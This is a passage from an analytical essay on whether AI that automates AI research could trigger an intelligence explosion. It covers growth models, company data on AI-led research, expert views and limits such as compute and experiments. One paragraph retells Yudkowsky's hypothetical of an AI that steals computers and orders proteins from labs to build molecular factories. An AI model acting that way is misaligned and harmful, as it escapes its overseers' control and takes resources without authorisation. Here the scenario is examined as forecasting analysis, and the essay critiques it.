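Ord's theorem gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of stepwise growth to reach infinite capability at a finite date. The generation times of all the cycles must add up to a finite total, and capability must rise without limit as the cycles continue. If the generation times added up to infinity, only a finite number of cycles would finish by any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains shrank so fast that capability never passed some level, even infinitely many cycles would leave it finite. When both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish by a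 fixed date, and capability has passed every finite level by then.

Intelligence can grow without limit in a finite time even if every cycle adds only 1, provided the cycles shorten quickly enough. If the length of the nth cycle is proportional to 1/n, they shorten slightly too slowly, but 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> is fast enough.

Ord uses two extreme cases to show how sharp this boundary is. In the first, the generation time falls as 1/n and each cycle multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>, but A never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the second, the generation time falls as 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> and the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A, yet the growth is singular. Suppose that A starts at 1 in both cases and the first cycle takes a year. In the first case, A has 620 digits after a little over two years. In the second, A takes about 100 years to reach infinity, and after 99 years it is only a little over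 400. Knowing whether growth is singular is therefore very little help in predicting how much will change in the next decade.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In an example that goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after 2 years, then 1 year, then 6 months and so on, because their designers run on them. Infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

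Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before. The fifth would have taken six weeks without this limit, but now takes three months, so it finishes at year 4. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed grows exponentially, 16-fold every year, but stays finite.

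Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used somewhat different figures, assuming that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, which would come to include machines. If a year's spending, at the initial price, bought as much research capacity as the whole human community had, the model reached infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore lengthened the wait less than fivefold, because nearly all the growth came from the feedback.

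He didn't believe the infinity was real, and wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, since that had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community, counting its machines, could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before his formula reached infinity.

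Moravec showed that computers don't need to improve exponentially to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The design times are then 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the design times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and their sum is infinite. These models make infinite speed look easy to reach because they assume that the whole cycle, including chip manufacture, speeds up along with the designers.

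### Floors, ceilings and phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the tools around it within seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system and would probably stop helping before long. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop and test. A successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. AI might shorten each of these loops considerably, but probably only down to some minimum.

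Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result using smooth equations with a delay. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, that compares how much a small gain in AI boosts later research with how much harder it makes further progress. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Faster research speeds up this growth only up to a point. For example, if the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small gain can grow at most fourfold in a year, however many researchers or computers are at work.

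His model also covers developers who learn from one another. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. Neither company could sustain an explosion alone, but together they produce 1.2 units of further improvement from each unit. This supports Hanson's view that the process could involve a whole industry, although nobody has measured the real values.

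Capability may also have a ceiling, and any growth curve that approaches one must eventually flatten. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe accelerating growth as always part of an S-curve. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes the distance to the limits of software as a parameter. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, a hyperbola might still fit well over most of that range, even if only for a few years.

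Several things could limit how far an intelligence explosion goes. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and it would still lose a sufficiently unfair game. Long before AI reasons perfectly, progress might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data. The first AI might also have a flaw that its successors inherit. Ord therefore warns against assuming that every explosion would end with a perfectly rational mind, or that two explosions would end at the same level.

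He expects that a minimum generation time would probably take effect first and a ceiling later, which would divide an explosion into phases. Suppose each cycle makes AI 50 per cent more capable. The first cycle takes a year, and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the last, but no cycle can take less than a month. (These figures are invented for the example.)

| Phase | What happens | Type of growth | In the example |
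|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential | 50% a year |
| 1 | AI does more of it, and cycles shorten | Faster than exponential | About 17,000-fold in nine years |
| 2 | Cycles can't get any shorter | Exponential, but much faster | About 130-fold a year |
| 3 | Capability approaches its ceiling | Slowing, then flat | Little further change |

Without the one-month minimum or a ceiling, capability would reach infinity after ten years. With the minimum, and with the ceiling still far away, it would be about 650,000 times its starting level by then.

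Runaway growth can bring superintelligence much sooner even if a ceiling eventually stops it. Burtsev runs scenarios that all have the same upper limit. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With strong feedback, superintelligence follows AGI in less than six months, although the reproduction number drops below 1 soon afterwards. Even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate the possibilities, so these figures aren't forecasts.

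### When the infinity comes from the measure

All of these models need a number for A, but there is no agreed way to assign one. As chess ratings showed, the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. A singularity depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity reaches infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, though more slowly. Ord therefore thinks we can test for singular growth without first deciding whether to use a measure or its logarithm.

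This doesn't work if one of the measures has a highest possible value. Imagine an AI system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. After ten months it gets everything right. Now measure the same system by the average number of tasks per mistake:

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
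| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is a perfect hyperbola with a singularity in month 10, which only marks the point where the system stops making mistakes on one set of tasks. Physicists had the same problem with black holes. The first mathematical description of one contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape, and they took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

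Ord applies this to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a certain reliability. Even an infinite time horizon would only mean that the model could do that kind of task perfectly at any length, and it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

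Efficiency has a similar problem. Even unlimited efficiency, which would amount to unlimited computing power, might not help much with tasks where no program can check the answers, because much recent training depends on such checks. So A in the AI version of Jones's equation could become infinite while machines remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

### Why past returns can't settle the question

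Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the process, and measurements cover only part of it. In the example with the three-month minimum, the curve that reaches infinity and the curve that doesn't are identical for the first three years and nine months, so measuring the speed of computers during that time would give the same figures in both cases.

Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. In the simple equation, that would mean r is above 1, which leads to a singularity. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure grows about 310-fold in a year and never reaches infinity. Low returns don't rule out a singularity, because a new method could raise them later.

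Measurement error also makes an explosion hard to detect early. With λ at 0.5, the difference between a β of 0.4 and one of 0.6 decides whether there is an explosion, yet the first 32-fold improvement takes 4.4 years in the explosive case and 5.8 in the other. Noisy data could easily hide a gap of that size. Burtsev adds that a process just past the threshold looks much like ordinary acceleration at first, and that extra money and computing power can produce rapid progress without any self-amplification.

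Estimates of the returns to research are still useful. Ord treats returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as limited evidence against one. He would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling, and at how far and how quickly generation times could shrink. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

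## What has been measured of AI improving AI

AI companies now publish a lot about how much of their research AI does. There is less evidence on how much faster the research has become, and even less on whether the gains lead to further gains.

### How much of the work AI does

Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. This is a large change in how engineers work, but the share is a poor measure of how fast they work, because they still have to decide what the code should do and check that it does so. A model can also easily write more code than a job needs.

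Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that AI "leads", meaning that people supervise only at a high level. The estimate rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate isn't independent. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's data, but that Anthropic reports no case of AI completing a task entirely on its own.

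AI can lead a large share of the work and still speed up research only modestly. If the work AI leads used to take 26 per cent of the time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what AI did.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. OpenAI also published how often its models needed help. According to Naam, the models succeeded without help on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 per cent reliability. Someone had to step in on more than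 half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

Both the announcement and the figures can be right, because an intern who gets stuck can ask for help. But needing help matters a great deal in a loop that is supposed to run without people. If a model succeeded at 86 per cent of quarter-hour steps and could never notice or repair a mistake, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour job. This estimate is too pessimistic because real models catch some of their mistakes, but it shows how quickly small failure rates compound. OpenAI's task figures stop in July, before it released GPT-6 Astra, so they may be out of date.

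*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports an independent test of agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the one paper it was tested on. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the agents could evidently do the programming, so they probably lacked judgement about what would answer the question.

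Anthropic similarly distinguishes running an experiment that people have defined from deciding which research goals are worth pursuing, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*. The company also acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of progress. Its headline figure estimates the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. The tasks are mostly in software. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about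 seven months since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

AI speeding up its own development can't explain much of the initial drop in the doubling time. The faster trend began in 2024, and AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. New training methods and rapidly growing budgets are likelier causes, though we would also expect the doubling time to shrink early in an intelligence explosion.

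The measure has also reached its ceiling. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could establish only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks. The best-known measure could therefore no longer show whether progress was speeding up, just as AI began to take over a substantial part of the research.

At a stricter standard of 80 per cent reliability, METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at about three hours. Naam extrapolates to roughly four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ. The comparison would matter less if the research horizon were growing just as fast. A 16-fold gap is four doublings, so at one doubling every four months, research would be only 16 months behind the benchmark.

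OpenAI's data show no such growth. The July results were about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year, but if the horizon had been doubling every four months, it should have been clearly longer by July. This may be because researchers gave the models harder jobs as the models improved. Still, the data seem to be better evidence about the loop than METR's benchmark, because they come from people using AI to build AI.

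### Has AI progress become faster?

According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, METR has since measured the pace of progress inside Anthropic, with extensive access to the company. METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. A few days before METR published, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

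This is the strongest evidence so far that something has changed, because outsiders with access to the company produced it. It has three weaknesses. It covers only well-specified tasks, which AI already does best. Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version, so other researchers can't check the calculation. And the pace could have doubled for reasons other than AI doing research. Hyperdimensional reports that critics, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees writing in a personal capacity, complained about the redactions or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. Some of these critics work for Anthropic's competitors, but anyone can check whether their objections are reasonable.

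A company's AI progress could speed up because its software improved faster, because it spent more on hardware, or both. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, over the past decade computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI algorithms about threefold. Together, these increase "effective compute", the combined effect of more hardware and better software, roughly 11-fold a year. If a company made two years' progress at this pace in one year while its hardware kept growing as before, its software efficiency would have to improve about 34-fold that year, which is 3.2 times its previous exponential rate. If hardware spending had also jumped, software would need to have sped up much less, or perhaps not at all.

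Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement requires AI to have caused the acceleration. Woodhouse therefore goes too far in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post accompanying a video for the campaign group the Midas Project, by arguing that Anthropic has largely met this definition if the doubling is real. Even if AI did cause the acceleration, a single doubling in pace is compatible with feedback that soon fades.

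### Estimates of the returns to software research

Whether feedback would fade depends largely on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. Eth and Davidson say this number must be above 1 for runaway growth. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated it from the history of several kinds of software. They measured how much less computing power newer programs needed for the same performance, and compared this with estimates of the research effort behind them. The number was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Eth and Davidson thought the evidence as a whole suggested that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. For their later model, Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

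| Ratio | Where it comes from | Each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Davidson and Houlden's low end | 2.8 times as long |
| 0.8 | Epoch, chess | 19% longer |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden's median | 11% shorter |
| 1.4 | Epoch, computer vision | 18% shorter |
| 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden's high end | 39% shorter |

(The last column follows from Eth and Davidson's formula.) The plausible range includes both a quick fizzle and a rapid explosion, and its middle is so close to the threshold that a small error would change the answer. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power became much cheaper while people were doing the research, and some of the gains attributed to researchers probably came from better computers. In a software-only explosion, the stock of computers would stay about the same.

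Naam is much more pessimistic. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In terms of Burtsev's reproduction number, this means that each unit of improvement in AI currently leads to about 0.1 to 0.2 units of further improvement. Those gains produce smaller gains in turn, and together they add 11 to 25 per cent to the original improvement, which would be useful to a company but far short of an explosion. The economist Tom Cunningham and his colleagues also concluded in September 2026 that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for runaway growth.

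Naam's figure and the ratios in the table differ so much partly because they measure different things. Eth and Davidson use their ratio to predict what happens once AI can do all the research, and they treat doubling the software's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Naam starts from current data on each link in the chain and finds diminishing returns at every one. He doesn't think full autonomy would remove them. They disagree largely about whether adding a great many AI researchers would produce much more progress.

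In the essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam compares experiments on groups of AI agents with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. He finds that more agents get through many problems faster but help surprisingly little in solving harder ones, where the gains may stop altogether. Models that predict an explosion assume far larger gains. The difference is already clear at 100 agents and reaches orders of magnitude at a billion.

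His extrapolation to a billion agents is much less secure than his comparison at 100. He admits that there are few experiments and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result. A prominent counterexample is OpenAI's reported proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many people credit that proof to a large group of agents. But mathematics suits large groups unusually well, because a program may be able to check which of a thousand attempted proofs is correct, whereas each of a thousand proposals for a better AI system may need an expensive experiment.

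### What could stall the loop

Those experiments require computing power, which can't be copied the way software can. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold and the number of computers stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The AI researchers would also need some of those computers to run on.

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how much a shortage of computing power would limit AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, on which Nordhaus's model also depends. In their simplest version it was about 2.6, which means that plentiful researchers could make up for scarce computing power. When they allowed for frontier experiments getting more expensive as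 the largest models grow, it was about zero, which means that extra researchers would add little without more computing power.

Nearly the same data therefore support opposite conclusions. Which is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test each idea at close to full scale. Methods often work in a small model and fail in a large one, so computing power is probably a real constraint. But a skilled researcher wastes fewer experiments than a poor one, and nobody knows how much further a superhuman researcher could reduce that waste.

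People in the field already worry about the trade-off between using computing power for research and selling it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one researcher said that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If that is right, replacing researchers will save companies money but leave them less computing power to sell to customers, whose payments finance new computers.

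Data could be another constraint. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in Transformer, AI can write its own mathematics problems for training because the answers are easy to check. For work that no program can check, AI would probably have to learn from far fewer examples, as people do, and that may take a new method. AI might discover such a method itself, but this would require the kind of original research at which it is still weakest.

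Genewein and colleagues are less worried about data, because models may be able to learn from their own experience in simulations and in the real world. They also discuss other obstacles:

- Each further step in ability might take exponentially more effective compute, so that ability would grow only linearly.
- More capable systems might need so much computing power to run that they cancel out much of the gain from efficiency.
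- Present methods might reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

They expect obstacles like these to eventually turn any hyperbolic growth into an S-curve. They don't know at what point, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. They recommend tracking the obstacles along with the degree of automation.

They also show how much could change without any feedback. They conservatively estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Someone who saw the price of AI research fall that fast could easily mistake it for an intelligence explosion, even if people made all the improvements.

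### The Cambridge paper and the sceptics

In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) argue that automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The paper is the most prominent recent case for taking an explosion seriously. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity. Some of them run the research they describe, so they are well informed, but their employers benefit if people believe AI is about to become extremely powerful.

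They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. These automated researchers would build better successors, increasing the effective workforce again. HotNews.ro reports in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that they consider automated research the most likely source of an explosion, because AI already contributes to research and companies can put improved systems to use quickly. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), they estimate from historical data that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing held it back, so that a year's progress would take about five weeks.

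A tenfold acceleration could come from the number of researchers alone, without runaway feedback. Going from thousands of researchers to millions is roughly a thousandfold increase. Even if their work overlapped so much that progress rose only with the cube root of their number, progress would be ten times faster. This makes the estimate easier to believe than it first appears, but only if computing power doesn't limit them. If Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of about zero is right, most of the new researchers would lack the computing power to run experiments.

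Training time is another difficulty, which the paper acknowledges. A large model takes three months or more to train. If progress were ten times faster than it is now, about two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace would have to happen during a single training run. Companies would have to shorten the runs or get most of their gains from changes they can make to a finished model. Ord's argument about generation times also applies, since a minimum training time would rule out singular growth, though not a very fast explosion.

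The researchers don't claim that an intelligence explosion has begun, but they think the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point. They describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, Diario TI reports. They also accept that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

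El Louadi writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that, sixty years after Good's paper, the record contains "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. He argues that every experiment in self-improvement has produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that humans devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025.

On a strict definition El Louadi is still right, since no AI system has repeatedly built better successors without people. Naam comes close to the same view in his review of the evidence from 2026. He sees real progress in AI that helps researchers and in large models that train smaller ones, but no clear evidence of systems that improve themselves autonomously, despite some recent claims by the Chinese company Alibaba. However, El Louadi wrote in November 2025, and AI's share of the work has grown enormously since then. His view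 that people simply buy AI progress with money and computers is harder to maintain now that AI leads a quarter of one company's research.

His evidence for diminishing returns is also weaker than it looks. He notes that the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, and by 2025 the best AI models were too close to that limit to gain another 16 points. He also argues that if AI were improving itself, each improvement should need less effort, but the models of runaway growth don't require that.

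So the data support Chan and colleagues' claim that AI is taking over AI research, but not yet the further claim that the gains are strong enough to sustain themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reached much the same conclusion after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to slow automated research if necessary. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but said that how far this would accelerate AI is much less well understood.

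### What AI researchers expect

Experts disagreed in the same way before most of these measurements existed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research in July 2025. According to CSET, some observers see today's tools as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see them as an ordinary extension of the software researchers have always used.

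In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former employees of the leading AI companies and nine of them academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Their predictions diverged after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies.

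These interviews show how researchers reason, but we can't use them to estimate what the whole field believes. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They looked for people who had written papers on self-improvement, spoken at workshops on related subjects or been recommended by earlier participants. Anyone who considered the idea silly probably had less reason to spend an hour discussing it. The academics may be more sceptical because they see less of what the newest models can do, or because they have less to gain from believing in them.

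Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at research to themselves. They cited the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power. Others thought companies would have to release their best models to satisfy investors. If the majority is right, tests of public models will detect the feedback late, and outsiders will depend on what companies disclose or on the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

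## From intelligence to control over matter

If AI took over all AI research, the direct result would be better software. For a singularity to transform human life, or for intelligence to rearrange planets or stars, better thinking must also produce more power over the physical world, in the form of cures, factories, power stations and machines that build other machines.

### The argument from human dominance

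Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, from his debate with Hanson, is one reason to expect greater intelligence to bring greater control over matter. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and similar in design, yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. A larger improvement in intelligence might give a machine far more power over the world than we have.

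In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also argues that large gains in ability did not require exponentially more effort from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is a great simplification. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

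He describes how such an AI might use its intelligence to gain physical power. It first improves itself using computers it can buy or steal. When those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict protein structures. It then emails orders for custom proteins to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which make faster processors and other advanced equipment.

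The main objection to the comparison with apes is that human power comes more from accumulated culture than from individual brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably, partly on a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate plenty of nardoo but did not know how to prepare it properly, and they wasted away and died. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations.

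Experiments give the objection some support. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were much better at learning from others. History also gives the objection some support, because our brains have been roughly their present size for at least 200,000 years, and for most of that time our most advanced technology was made of stone and wood.

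If this is right, our ancestors may have crossed a threshold once, when they became able to build on what others had learned. A machine more intelligent than us would not necessarily make a second leap of the same size.

But culture also depends on intelligence. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk or read. AI systems, by contrast, start with much of our written culture, and Genewein and colleagues think AI culture could evolve much faster than ours because AI systems can pool what they learn. So the objection weakens the inference from brain size to power, but it gives little reason to think AI would be weak. It does suggest that AI's power would grow with practical experience, much of which nobody has written down and some of which would take time to gain.

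### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, divide the route from thinking to physical power into stages. An intelligence explosion leads to a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress. The technology explosion then leads to an industrial explosion, in which automated industry rapidly expands itself. They expect the technology explosion to fit at least a century of progress into a decade. At that pace, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come only about three months after the Manhattan Project began.

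Their calculation uses Jones's equation for research. For the whole economy, they set λ, which allows for duplicated work, at 0.75, and β, which allows for ideas getting harder to find, at 2.4. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by

0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

To fit a century of such progress into a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in that time, or roughly double every year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. That is about a ten-million-fold increase in a decade. By the equation, this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

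This first version of the model treats thinking as the only input to research. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had already attacked that assumption in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. The title is his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his view, nobody, however intelligent, could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but scientists have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace. One of the five "heresies" about AI that Kelly (2017) later listed is that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

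Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, but he objects to the idea that discoveries would come in hours or days. His objection is a good reply to Yudkowsky's story about proteins, but a weaker one to a forecast of progress over decades.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several replies. Overall progress is an average across fields, so it can be fast even if medicine and particle physics stall. AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and run others in parallel. They could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments.

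The point about averages does not help much here, because progress in mathematics does not increase control over matter until someone builds something with it. Simulation works well where we know the laws and can calculate their effects, as with air flowing over a wing, but less well for ageing, where biologists do not yet know what to put in the model.

The argument about better experiments is the most convincing. Suppose one of a thousand possible causes explains a disease, and each experiment takes a month. Testing the causes one at a time could take 999 months, but a scientist who can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining causes needs only ten. No amount of intelligence can guarantee success with fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments. A laboratory with a thousand sets of equipment could test every cause at once, but it would still need the month that each experiment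 takes.

To allow for equipment and physical labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version of the model that weights thinking at 70 per cent and physical inputs at 30 per cent. With physical inputs fixed, speeding up progress tenfold then takes about 80 times as much thinking, up from about 21 times in the original version. This is a small obstacle if thinking grows ten-million-fold, but the formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment.

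In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic model, in which AI researchers run out of work they can do in parallel as their numbers grow, so the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that on this model the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear", but they still think it more likely than not. Their confidence therefore depends on how well thinking can substitute for equipment, a question that is also unsettled for computing power in AI research.

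Many AI researchers seem to expect technological progress to speed up dramatically only some time after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty.

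### Where checking is cheap

AI has recently advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. Genewein and colleagues list examples from 2026. OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a program verify each step of a proof. Developers used AI to translate Bun, a software tool with 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in less than two weeks. AI also found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, checked that they were real and drafted fixes. Some of the other mathematical results on the list have not yet been confirmed, but mathematicians can check them without waiting for anything to grow or be built.

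In the list's one medical example, AI agents compete to propose new uses for existing drugs. These proposals could save researchers a lot of time, but somebody still has to test them in cells and then in patients.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, shows how much AI can do for a laboratory science. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, and estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years to match one year of its output. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century, and a structure alone doesn't reveal everything a protein does. AlphaFold also solved much of the problem that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario solves just before it builds molecular factories. No such factories have followed, so predicting structures was evidently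 not the only difficult step. A superintelligence might solve the remaining problems, but we can't infer from AlphaFold that it would solve them quickly.

A randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026 tested whether AI could help novices in the laboratory. The 153 participants attempted a set of biology tasks using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group completed the central sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

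Only about four or five people in each group finished the sequence, so the trial could not rule out a useful benefit from AI. The models tested are also more than a year old. But language models were already scoring well on written biology tests, so the result is a reason not to treat such scores as a measure of what people can do in the laboratory. The trial provides little evidence about an AI that controls its own laboratory robots, because it would not depend on a beginner's manual skill.

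### Robots that build robots

Robots would remove the need for human hands and could also make industry grow much faster. Today, a country that doubles its factories soon runs out of people to work in them. If robots could do all the work, including making more robots, the number of workers could grow along with the factories.

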